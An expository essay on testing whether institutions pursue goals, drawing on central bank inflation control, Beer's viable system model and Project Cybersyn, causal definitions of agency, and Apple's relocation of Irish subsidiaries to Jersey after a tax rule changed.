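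But the disturbances may have been mild in those years. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2003), Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also been higher there to begin with. Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for this, they found no evidence that targeting had improved performance. Their result counts against the idea that announcing a target helps a central bank control inflation. But the banks without formal targets were also trying to keep inflation low, so the result doesn't show that central banks fail to control it.

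The fourth step asks what the bank did. The economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule in *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993), and showed that it closely matched the Fed's interest rate from 1987 to 1992:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap + 2.

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. If inflation rises from 2 to 4 per cent while the output gap is zero, the interest rate rises from 4 to 7 per cent. It has to rise by more than inflation because the difference between the interest rate and inflation restrains borrowers.

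In *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (2000), Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated how strongly the Fed responded to expected inflation. Before Volcker became chairman in 1979, it raised its interest rate by about 0.83 points for each point of expected inflation. This was the right direction but too small a change, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose. Cheaper borrowing encouraged spending and tended to push prices up further, which is positive feedback. Under Volcker and Greenspan, the estimate is 2.15 points, enough to make borrowing more expensive in real terms and counteract the inflation.

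Inaccurate information about the economy may be part of the explanation. Athanasios Orphanides showed in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001) that Taylor's rule recommends quite different interest rates when applied to the figures officials had at the time than when applied to later revisions. A central bank that overestimates how much the economy can produce will underestimate inflationary pressure, much as a thermostat mounted beside a radiator reads a temperature higher than that of the room.

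The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was a much larger disturbance. British inflation reached 5.1 per cent in November 2021, when the Bank's rate was still 0.1 per cent. Taylor's rule, with no output gap, would have given a rate of more than 8 per cent. Inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The Bank raised its rate to 5.25 per cent by August 2023. Inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024 but had risen again to 3.8 per cent by September 2025.

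The Bank's slow start may be defensible. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so a bank that reacts only to current inflation will tend to act too late and then overshoot. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same fault in a machine that chases a light in ever wider swings. To avoid this, the Bank aims at its forecast of inflation, and in late 2021 it expected the surge to fade. On this reading, the forecast is the controlled variable. But the Bank could use a forecast that always returns to 2 per cent to excuse any miss, so inflation itself still has to return to target within a few years.

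Inflation mostly came back down, but the Bank did not cause all of the fall. In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early surge in the United States to energy and food prices and to shortages. Inflation falls somewhat as such shocks pass, even if a central bank does nothing. The episode is good evidence that central banks respond to inflation, but weaker evidence about how much of the fall they caused.

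Turkey comes closer to the fifth step. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had repeatedly dismissed central bank governors, pressed for lower interest rates while prices were rising. The bank cut its rate from 19 per cent in September 2021 to 14 per cent by the end of the year and later to 8.5 per cent. Annual inflation rose from just under 20 per cent to more than 85 per cent in October 2022. After the 2023 election the bank raised its rate to 50 per cent, and inflation had fallen to about 33 per cent by September 2025. Energy prices also contributed to the rise, but few other countries had inflation anywhere near as high. The bank lost control of inflation when political pressure kept it from raising rates.

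### Targets inside firms

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described companies as pursuing targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. When a result falls short of its target, managers look for a remedy, and they tend to deal with one problem at a time. They search less when results are satisfactory.

A firm that only aims to reach a profit target should search less for profitable changes after a windfall, while a profit maximizer should keep searching. But the firm with a target corrects only shortfalls, not surpluses, like a heater with no cooler. Cyert and March found that firms also adjust their targets in light of past results. If a company lowers its sales target after every bad year, its sales will never be far from the target, even if they are collapsing. An analyst who infers the target from sales will then wrongly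 conclude that the company is controlling them, so the target has to come from budgets or other documents written beforehand.

Dividends are a more regular case. John Lintner interviewed managers at 28 American companies for a 1956 paper and found that most aimed to pay out a certain share of earnings, but moved towards it gradually. His estimates for American companies as a whole suggest a target of about half of earnings, with firms closing about 30 per cent of the gap between the current dividend and the target each year. If a company that earns $2 a share and pays $1 sees its earnings rise to $3 and stay there, its target dividend becomes $1.50, but it pays only $1.15 in the first year and about $1.26 in the second.

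Smooth dividends don't pass Powers's test by themselves. A company chooses its own dividend and nothing pushes on it directly, so keeping it constant may be just a habit. The evidence is stronger when managers change other things to protect the dividend. For *Payout Policy in the 21st Century* (2005), Alon Brav, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Roni Michaely surveyed and interviewed financial executives, some of whom described selling assets, borrowing heavily or laying off staff to avoid a cut.

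Reported earnings may be the nearest thing in a firm to a controlled variable, since customers, costs and exchange rates constantly disturb them. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports that about 80 per cent of surveyed executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like to meet an earnings target. The survey did not record whether they actually did so. Their answers also suggest that the controlled variable is the reported figure rather than the company's value, since cutting useful research can reduce that value.

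### Who sets the reference value

The test can identify a reference value without showing where it came from. In Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England pursues it, while the Federal Reserve announced its own target of 2 per cent in 2012. The two banks could respond to inflation in the same way and get the same result on the test. Ashby's scheme explains why. A controller who tells a perfect regulator which outcome to produce has complete control over that outcome, but an observer of the disturbances and responses sees only that the regulator succeeds. Finding out whose target it is requires reading the law or watching what happens when somebody changes the target.

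Like McGregor and colleagues, Virgo and colleagues treat the goal as something the observer attributes to the system. In their framework, the observer chooses a set of good states, and the system regulates if, from at least one starting point, it stays in those states for ever. This seems too sceptical for an institution with a written target, since the document exists whether or not anyone is observing. The caution is fair for firms, though, because an analyst might pick almost any stable figure in the accounts and call it a goal.

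Control also does not show that a system understands what it is doing. A thermostat passes every step of the test without any model of what its switching does. A system can have the goal and still fail to achieve it. Erdoğan said that high interest rates cause inflation. If he believed it, he may have wanted low inflation as much as any central banker but been mistaken about how to get it.

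## The viable system model of organizations

An organization can control a variable well and still not survive. A hospital might keep its waiting list at the target length and then close because its patients have moved away. Stafford Beer, a management consultant, spent 30 years working out what else an organization needs. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) claims that five functions are necessary and sufficient for an organism or organization to maintain its own identity.

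An analyst who applies the model looks at who does which job and who can pass information to whom, not at how well the organization's decisions fit a goal. A hospital meant to treat the poor, a hospital meant to enrich its owners and a smuggling ring could all meet the model's criteria.

### The five functions in a hospital

Beer numbered the functions as Systems 1 to 5 and treated audit as a branch of System 3. The table below uses an imaginary hospital to illustrate each function, as defined in *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016).

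| Function | In the hospital | What should go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (System 1) | Emergency, surgery, maternity and other departments, each running its own daily work | Nobody treats the patients |
| Coordination (System 2) | Shared schedules for beds and operating theatres | Departments fight over beds, and surgeons cancel operations at the last minute |
| Internal control (System 3) | Managers who divide money and staff among the departments | A quiet ward keeps nurses whom the emergency department badly needs |
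| Audit (System 3*) | Inspections and informal visits to the wards | Managers believe waiting times that a department has misreported |
| Planning (System 4) | A group that studies new treatments and the local population | The hospital enlarges its maternity ward while births are falling |
| Identity or policy (System 5) | The board, which decides what kind of hospital it should be | Planners open a cancer centre, managers cut its budget, and nobody settles the dispute |

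The channels between the functions matter as much as the functions. Departments negotiate targets and budgets with the internal managers and answer to them for the results. The shared schedules resolve most clashes before a manager hears of them, and audits let managers check what the departments report. Only the departments and the planners deal directly with the outside world. The board keeps the planners and the internal managers in balance, which is difficult if there are two planners and eighty people in the finance office.

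According to a journal article that Beer quotes with approval, businesses easily see why they need operations, internal control and policy, but often fail to see why they need coordination and planning. Beer adds that without planners, directors tend to go back to running daily operations, because most of them earned their promotions there and know those problems best. He compares such a business to a cat without a forebrain, which kicks when prodded but can't think ahead.

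Beer also claims that each operating unit repeats the whole structure. The surgery department has its own teams, its own rota, a budget holder, someone who follows new techniques and a head who decides what to specialize in. The hospital is itself one operating unit of a national health service. Beer gives units so much autonomy because, by Ashby's law of requisite variety, no central office can handle enough information to direct every action. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) stresses that the functions need not be separate departments, so in a village clinic one doctor might perform all five.

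### Project Cybersyn

Beer's most ambitious application of the model was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalizing firms faster than it could learn to manage them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency CORFO, wrote to Beer for help, and Beer arrived that November. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how the team mapped CORFO onto the model's five functions. Committees for each industry were the operations, a data-processing centre provided coordination, and CORFO's general managers provided internal control. Most state enterprises had no planning function. Beer intended System 5 to represent the president, but when he explained the model to Allende, Allende said that System 5 was the people.

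The project, called Cybersyn, had four parts.

| Part | Intended use | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Carry production figures from every state firm to a computer in Santiago | The government used it regularly, though each firm could send figures only once a day |
| Statistical software | Detect unusual changes in a factory's figures | It produced its first results in March 1972, but its warnings came too late to be of much use |
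| Economic simulator | Try out policies before adopting them | It never got past the experimental stage |
| Operations room | Let senior officials see the figures and decide together | The team finished a prototype in December 1972, but it never became operational |

Under the original design, a warning went first to the factory's manager, who had a fixed time to solve the problem before anyone higher up heard of it. This rule was meant to protect the operating units' autonomy. In practice, staff alerted the factory, CORFO and the project's director at the same time, according to *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's 2011 book about the project.

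In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike against the government. Officials used the telex network to learn which roads were open and where fuel and materials were needed, and exchanged about 2,000 messages a day. One official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. In *Project Cybersyn*, an essay adapted from the book, Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Shalizi agrees that it bought time, but points out that the software and the operations room seem to have played no part, and that telegrams would have worked as well. The strike ended in a political compromise in which Allende brought senior military officers into the cabinet. The armed forces overthrew the government in September 1973.

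Medina considers Cybersyn neither a complete failure nor the revolution in management that Beer wanted. The government had previously waited about six months for economic statistics, but after the strike it received daily reports based on figures a few days old. However, most workers never knew the system existed, and many of the engineers saw it as a technical tool for ordinary management. Beer maintained that Cybersyn would work properly only as a whole. Nobody ever ran the whole system, so its success during the strike and the government's fall are both weak evidence about whether the model is right.

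### Could any organization fail the test?

Most of the evidence for the model comes from case studies. Beer took systems that were already viable, mapped them onto the model and checked whether the same pattern appeared. He reports that it did, in organizations ranging from a bakery to national governments. But matches are easy to find when the criteria are loose. Beer recalls Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if all you care about is its extent in space and time. Beer's matches are therefore weak evidence unless the analyst could have failed to find one of the functions.

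Suppose a weekly street market has lasted for centuries. The stallholders are its operations and prices do some of the coordination, but nobody plans for it or sets its policy. A critic could say this refutes the model. A defender could answer that the market has no identity of its own to maintain, or that the town council, which licenses the stalls, performs the missing functions. Either answer may be reasonable, but if an analyst chooses between them after seeing that the market survived, no result could count against the model.

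Beer also considers the related objection that any organization available to study must be viable by definition. He replies that it may be about to die, like the makers of buggy whips, or may survive only at enormous cost. This reply turns the model into a forecast that organizations without one of the functions will fail sooner or cost more to keep going. Beer also proposed sending a team to revive dying organizations or, failing that, conduct post-mortems. This would at least add failures to the evidence, though investigators who know that a company has died will probably find something missing. It would be better to score organizations on the functions in advance and then see which ones fail.

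Defenders can also treat the model as a tool for diagnosis. Beer reports that an experienced user can find about half a dozen causes for concern in a day or so, including some that managers have tried to hide. According to *Value, Variety and Viability* (2011), Beer's 1985 book *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* treats such an analysis as a set of conventions that are more or less useful, rather than true or false. That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that the five functions are necessary and sufficient. Showing that the model is useful would also require a comparison, for example with consultants who spend the same amount of time in the same company without it.

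Schwaninger and Scheef made the most serious attempt to refute the model. They analysed 261 questionnaires, mostly completed by senior managers and owners, from a business congress in Austria. The respondents described how far their companies had each function and rated company culture on scales such as open to closed and adaptive to unadaptive. Schwaninger and Scheef used the culture ratings as their measure of viability.

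Companies with stronger operations, coordination, planning and identity had better ratings. Internal control did not help once Schwaninger and Scheef took the other functions into account, and among the 80 small firms it was associated with worse ratings. They suggest that internal control now takes forms, such as teams and networks, that their questions missed, and they conclude that they did not falsify the model. But the lack of a measurable benefit from internal control fits poorly with the claim that all five functions are necessary.

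The survey also tested a weaker claim than Beer's. It found that a more developed function usually went with a better culture, but it couldn't show that organizations die without that function, because every company in the sample was still operating. Schwaninger and Scheef also counted how many functions were strongly developed in each company. Of the 353 companies in these counts, more than they used in the main analysis, 212 had no strongly developed function and none had all five. A weakly developed function may be enough for survival, but then the model needs a threshold below which a function counts as missing.

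The same person rated both the functions and the culture, so respondents who liked their company could have produced much of the association by rating both highly. The companies' financial results over the previous three years were inconclusive. Frost's 2005 dissertation used a better outcome measure. According to Schwaninger and Scheef, Frost studied knowledge-sharing groups of Siemens employees and found that the strength of the functions correlated strongly with the groups' long-term existence. Crisan Tran's 2006 dissertation on start-ups had mixed results, though planning had a significant positive effect.

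Schwaninger and Scheef know of no published case in which applying the model failed. Given how many consultants and researchers have used it, this probably reflects which cases they publish more than how reliably the model works. Recent papers have mostly put the model to new uses. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) describes an experiment in which generative AI helped to assess research, and interprets this help as support for a university's internal control. *Serendipity with Generative AI* (2026) uses the five functions as a framework for reusing knowledge, and *Pathways to AGI* argues that an AI model can be very capable at operations while lacking the higher functions. None of these papers compares organizations that have a function with those that lack it.

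### Is a system's purpose what it does?

Beer is also known for the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He reasoned that there is no point in crediting a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. The maxim is a useful caution against trusting mission statements. *Systems* (2024) goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that an institution was designed to produce exactly the results it does.

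The blogger Scott Alexander objects that people use the maxim mainly for far-fetched claims. His example, quoted in *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025), is the argument that because the police solve crimes badly, their purpose must be to tolerate crime. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a follow-up whose title uses the maxim's initials, points out that New York's buses carry passengers, emit carbon dioxide and crush ants, but only carrying passengers is their purpose. Alexander accepts a milder version of the maxim, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes as the most popular defence. Under this version, if a system keeps failing at its official purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it has a hidden purpose at which it succeeds.

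The milder version gives a hypothesis to test, since a system can also keep failing because its task is hard or its budget is small. Powers's test of disturbing a variable can separate aims from side effects. If the city buys electric buses, emissions fall and nobody at the bus company tries to raise them again, which suggests they were a side effect. If a bridge closes, however, the company finds another route for its passengers. Similarly, if a police force wanted to tolerate crime, it would have a reason to leave a better forensic technique unused.

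### Decisions that nobody answers for

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist and writer Dan Davies uses Beer's ideas to explain harmful decisions that nobody seems to have made. In 1999, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport killed 440 squirrels in a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following rules written by people who had not imagined this case. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which the people who deal with the victims can't change the decision and those who could change it never hear about the consequences.

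In Beer's terms, the organization has no working channel to carry an alarm from operations to someone with the power to respond. Cybersyn's warnings were meant to provide one. Davies also argues that the pursuit of shareholder value has weakened the functions that look ahead and decide what a company is for, especially in heavily indebted companies.

Davies's account explains how an institution can do something terrible without anyone wanting it, which is a reason not to infer a purpose from every result. But Davies, like Beer, relies on cases chosen because something went wrong. Many organizations with equally rigid rules may never produce such results.

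Managers can also leave out a channel deliberately. An airline that gives its gate staff no power to rebook passengers saves money, and its managers avoid many arguments. If the managers simply overlooked the channel, a law that makes the airline pay stranded passengers may change little at first, because the people who could fix the problem still don't hear about it. If they left it out to save money, they should find a way to hear complaints soon after the law takes effect.

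## Whether behaviour changes when its consequences change

If a new law makes an airline pay stranded passengers, and the airline responds by starting to let its gate staff rebook passengers, that response is better evidence of its goals than years of behaviour under the old law. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of response to define an agent, which is roughly a system that would adapt how it behaves if its actions influenced the world differently.

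One example from Kenton and colleagues is a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm found out, it would probably change its price. They contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, and may therefore count the rock as an agent.

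### Variables and mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left the rest. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent.

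The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables, whose values can change from trial to trial. Each has a mechanism that determines how it depends on the others. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule of behaviour.

If an experimenter picks up the mouse once and puts it on the left square, this changes an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt. To change a mechanism, the experimenter could put the cheese mostly on the left from then on, for long enough that the mouse can learn this.

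| Cheese is on the right | Mouse moves the way it chose | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| 10% | 25% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left in the second and third rows, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right in all four. Both should go right in the last row, because the two changes cancel out, so the experimenter has to change one mechanism at a time to distinguish them.

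Two further interventions test what the mouse's goal is and whether its choice is a decision. The mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, so it might want to be on a particular square for its own sake. To test this, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also carry the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses. If its rule for choosing no longer responds to where the cheese is, its earlier responses depended on what its choices led to, and the choice counts as a decision.

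### A habit and a goal with the same record

Suppose two ferry companies each sail at seven every morning, carrying workers across the bay to a factory that opens at eight. Both boats have been full for years, so the companies' records don't show whether either chose its timetable to attract passengers or sails at seven out of habit. Then the factory starts opening at ten. One company keeps sailing at seven with an empty boat, and the other moves its departure to nine. Similarly, a rise in country A's tax rate would show whether a firm books every sale there to keep its tax low or out of habit.

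The second company may care about carrying passengers or only about their fares. Suppose the council starts paying it a fixed sum per crossing in place of fares, and the factory changes its hours again. A company that wanted only the fares now has no reason to change its departure time. If it changes the time anyway, it may care about carrying the workers, or it may expect the council to cancel the contract if the boats are empty, in which case its income still depends on having passengers.

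Psychologists use similar interventions on animals. According to the review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, they define goal-directed behaviour by two experiments. In the first, an animal that has learned to press a lever for food then gets the food whether or not it presses, and a goal-directed animal presses less. In the second, the experimenters make the food less valuable, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour they had just been fed than for one they had not.

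*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a long series of studies in which moderately trained animals became less likely to press a lever for food once the food lost its value, but overtrained animals kept pressing. An institution's long record of success may likewise reflect habit rather than pursuit of a goal.

### Where the test depends on the analyst

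The thermostat wired to a cooler fails this test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Competition might shape firms as the designers shaped the thermostat. If every ferry company that sails at seven goes bankrupt and companies that sail at nine replace them, the ferry trade has adapted even though no single company has. An analyst therefore has to say whether they are testing a company or the whole trade.

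It can also be unclear what counts as a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the mouse can be described with or without separate mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only when they are included. The same problem arises with the ferry company. If its written policy is to sail an hour before the factory opens, the new opening time changes its departure time but not its policy, so the company looks like a device that takes the opening time as an input. But an analyst who treats the opening time as part of the background would say that the company changed its rule from "sail at seven" to "sail at nine", and would call it an agent.

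In a comment on zac_kenton's online summary of *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey argued that for this reason there is no full procedure for identifying agents in physical systems. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on such a division of variables, but replied that repeated situations suggest a natural one. What happens on a single occasion is an ordinary variable, and what persists long enough for the system to learn about it is a mechanism. This helps with institutions, but the analyst still has to decide how long to wait, because a five-year test would miss the response of a ferry company that takes six years to change its timetable. Everitt also said that the work's main value is conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant.

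Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but they assume that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can set each mechanism as they like. An institution may fail to respond because it doesn't know about a change or doesn't understand it. The smallest firms in the Texas electricity auction responded to their own costs but not to the nuclear outage. A single yes-or-no verdict would not show this difference.

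An institution that adapted well to almost any change would need to know a lot about its environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if a system chooses nearly as well as possible after each of a very large set of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices alone. The closer the choices are to optimal, the more accurate the model. They describe this result as a more precise version of the good regulator theorem, and it requires much more of the system than Conant and Ashby's original.

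The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as an insurer's forecast of hurricanes. It doesn't cover a firm whose prices affect what its rivals charge, although Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended. Few institutions face anything like the range of changes the proof requires. A firm that has adapted to three tax reforms, for example, may understand little beyond tax.

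### When a group counts as one agent

Kenton and colleagues' procedure treats decisions that serve the same goal variable as belonging to one agent. It therefore merges a person and a robot assistant who share a goal, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues set a different condition for groups. They check whether a detailed model of the members agrees under intervention with a simple model that has a single decision-maker.

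The comparison needs a dictionary with two parts. One part, τ, translates outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, for example by adding up what the members produce. The other part, ω, translates interventions, so that a tax on each member might become a tax on the group. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *i* in the dictionary,

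τ(outcome of the detailed model under *i*) = outcome of the simple model under ω(*i*),

where equality means that the outcomes have the same probabilities. If the single decision-maker in the simple model also responds rationally to some goal, the group counts as an agent with that goal.

A shared goal is not enough to meet this condition. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two decision-makers, who might be two departments choosing software for a company. The company gains 1 if both keep the old system, 2 if both adopt the new one and nothing if they differ. Both departments want to maximise the company's gain. But if each takes the other's choice as given, they can get stuck on the old system, because neither gains by switching alone. A single decision-maker who controlled both choices would always pick the new system, so the simple model gives a different answer and the departments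 do not count as one agent. They would count as one if each assumed the other would adapt to its choice, since both would then adopt the new system.

### Groups whose members never respond

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a fixed rule that no change elsewhere can alter. A non-trivial agent is one whose rule for responding differs between at least two contexts. For example, if every clerk in a licensing office applies the same checklist whatever the consequences, the office has no goal of its own that could make it switch to a different checklist.

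The proof also requires that every possible change to the simple model correspond to some change in the detailed one, and that the simple model keep all the detail in the information the group acts on. To see why the second condition matters, suppose a bank's clerks always lend to applicants who earn more than £30,000, but the simple model records only whether applicants have a job. If wages rise, the bank will approve more of the applicants with jobs. In the simple model, the bank seems to have changed its lending rule, although the clerks still follow the same one.

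The result is useful mainly as a warning about institutions with rigid staff. An office that replaces its clerks when their checklist causes trouble could still have goals, because its rules do respond to circumstances. A group also isn't an agent just because its members respond to circumstances, as people in a crowd leaving a stadium do.

### Five countries vote on pollution

Exact agreement between two models is too much to expect of a real institution, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version in a simulation. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, the smallest with 99 citizens and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If country *c* emits q_c and the world emits Q in total, citizen *i* of that country gets

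a_i q_c − b_i q_c² − d_i Q².

Each citizen gains from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and suffers from the world's. The researchers lowered each citizen's *a* by a different amount, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might. They then calculated the equilibrium, in which each country votes in response to the other countries' pollution.

They compared three ways of voting:

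- Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their whole utility function, and the country picks the level of pollution that maximizes the sum of the reports. Payments between citizens and the mechanism make honesty each citizen's best policy.
- Under median voting, each country adopts the median of the levels its citizens vote for, so half want at least that much pollution and half want at most that much.
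- Under a random dictator, a lottery picks one citizen from each country, and that citizen's preferences decide.

The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, A q_c − B q_c² − D Q². Such a country emits

q_c = A/(2B) − (D/B) Q.

The researchers estimated D/B for each country by changing preferences only in the other countries and observing how that country responded. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to predict each country's A/B from changes in the citizens' preferences, and tested the predictions on 500 new sets. As a baseline, they used a constant prediction, the pollution each country would choose without any intervention.

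| Voting mechanism | Error of the constant prediction | Error with each country as one agent | Effect of treating countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | Error falls by 95.0% |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | Error falls by 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | Error rises by 9.3% |

The errors are averages, summed over the five countries. For scale, with every parameter at the middle of its range, the five countries under VCG would emit about 8.3 units in total before any intervention.

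### What the simulation can support

Only the quality of the estimates was uncertain before the VCG test, because the country maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities, and that sum has exactly the form the simple model assumes. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this and use VCG as a check on the method. The remaining error comes from the neural network.

Median voting is the informative case, because nobody had built a country-level utility function into it. The researchers still assumed the function's form and that the interventions left D/B unchanged. The low error suggests that both assumptions were good enough here. But the citizens voted on a single quantity, which avoids the contradictions that majority votes on connected questions can produce.

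In the random dictator case, each country pursues one person's goal perfectly once the lottery has picked the dictators, and that goal has the assumed form. An observer who knew the winners could predict the pollution exactly. The simple model failed because it had to predict without knowing them, even though the researchers set D/B by hand to give it a better chance. So one fixed translation from citizens to country doesn't work when the person in charge keeps changing, although the country has a goal at any given moment.

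The baseline is the weakest part of the design. It is a constant prediction that ignores the interventions, so almost any model that predicted less pollution when citizens wanted less of it would do better. Under VCG, each country's pollution is a linear function of the changes in its own and other countries' preferences, so a linear regression on the five countries' average changes could predict the pollution exactly, without any reference to agents or goals. The 95 per cent improvement is evidence that the countries respond to their citizens' preferences in a regular way, but it gives no reason to prefer a description with goals.

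Treating countries as agents should help more with a new kind of change. If an outside event forces four of the countries to emit a combined one unit more, the simple model predicts that, at mid-range parameter values under VCG, the largest country will cut its own pollution by about 0.45 units. A regression of pollution on taxes cannot predict this directly, because its data include no such event. The researchers mention such questions as a reason to build models of countries as agents, but they drew their test interventions from the same distribution as the training ones. Their simulation therefore did not compare the models on new kinds of change, where goals would matter most.

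Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. They assume its citizens are rational, so the simulation can't show whether real voters or ministries combine into anything like an agent.

### What a test on a real institution would need

To test a real institution, the researcher first needs an outside change in the consequences of its actions. Changes that the institution chose itself are poor evidence, since whatever made it choose them may also have changed its behaviour. The institution must know about the change, be able to act on it and have had time to do so. Otherwise it may fail to respond only because it was unaware of the change or bound by a long contract. Comparing it with similar institutions that the change did not affect would show how it would have behaved anyway.

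As with the intentional stance, the researcher should fix the goal and a rival rule beforehand. For the ferry company, the rival might be "keep last year's timetable, and cancel sailings that run half empty for a month". That rule would also eventually end the seven o'clock sailing, so only the new nine o'clock sailing would be evidence for the goal over the rule. A second change that cuts the link between the supposed goal and whatever it might be a means to would help show whether the company pursues the goal for its own sake.

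Testing whether a state or company is one agent is harder still, because it requires interventions on its members. A researcher might check whether one set of goals predicts how a ministry responds to a new minister, to different information reaching its officials and to a change in its budget. The simulation had 1,000 interventions, while a real ministry might undergo a dozen in a generation. Firms are easier to study because there are many of them, and a change in tax law can change the consequences for some but not others.

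## How firms respond when a tax or regulatory route is closed

Closing a tax loophole is a rough test of whether the firms that used it have a goal of paying little tax. A firm with that goal should look for another way to pay little, while a firm that used the loophole out of habit or by accident should simply start paying the tax. Reaching the same result by new means is evidence of a goal, and the less the new means resemble the old ones, the harder it is to explain them as routine. This test is a special case of the causal definition of an agent, in which a change in the law cuts the link between an old action and its outcome.

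A firm that gives up after a route is closed is harder to interpret. It may have used the old route out of habit, or it may have found that the next-best scheme would cost $3 million a year in fees and save only $2 million. Giving up therefore counts against the goal only if a worthwhile route was still open and the firm could have known about it. The evidence for a goal is strong if the same firm lost one route and looked for another. It is moderate if firms as a group responded to a rule as they would if they had the goal, but nobody observed a particular firm changing routes. A firm's failure to take a cheap, legal saving is evidence against the goal.

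### Apple looks for a new tax home

Ireland used to treat many companies as tax-resident in the country they were run from, while the United States based residence on where they were incorporated. Apple had subsidiaries that were incorporated in Ireland but run from America, so they were tax-resident in neither country. BDO's *CJEU Rules Apple Must Pay EUR 13 Billion in State Aid Case* describes two of them, which had branches in Ireland but were not tax-resident there.

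In October 2013, five months after Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, defended the company's taxes before a US Senate subcommittee, Ireland announced that Irish companies could no longer be without a tax residence, according to ICIJ's *Leaked Documents Expose Secret Tale of Apple's Offshore Island Hop*. But for the time being they could still become resident in a country that did not tax their profits.

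The following March, Apple's legal advisers sent a questionnaire to Appleby, an offshore law firm. *Apple used Jersey for new tax haven after Ireland crackdown* reports that it covered seven jurisdictions, including Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and Jersey, and asked what each could offer Apple. The questions included whether Apple could get an official assurance of tax exemption and whether an Irish company could carry out management activities in the jurisdiction without paying local tax.

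In December 2014 two of Apple's Irish subsidiaries became tax-resident in Jersey, where their profits were tax-free, and a third became tax-resident in Ireland. The Irish Times' *Apple made key subsidiary Irish-resident for tax reasons in 2014* found no appreciable increase in Apple's annual Irish tax bill afterwards. This is probably partly because Ireland lets companies deduct the cost of intellectual property they buy. Ireland's reported output rose by about 26 per cent in 2015, and economists attribute much of the rise to Apple moving intellectual property there.

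This is strong evidence of a goal. A firm following the rule "keep last year's arrangement" would have left the subsidiaries where they were, and the questionnaire shows what Apple's advisers were looking for before they found it. Apple replied that the changes had not reduced its tax payments, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Shifted Billions of Dollars to Small Island of Jersey* (2017). That may well be true, but a firm passes this test if its tax stays low, even if it doesn't fall.

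The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that Apple's earlier tax treatment in Ireland had been unlawful state aid. Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024) gives the sum to be recovered as €14.3 billion. The ruling adds little to the test, because it concerned the years from 1991 to 2014 and Apple had already abandoned the structure. The ruling did not close Apple's new route.

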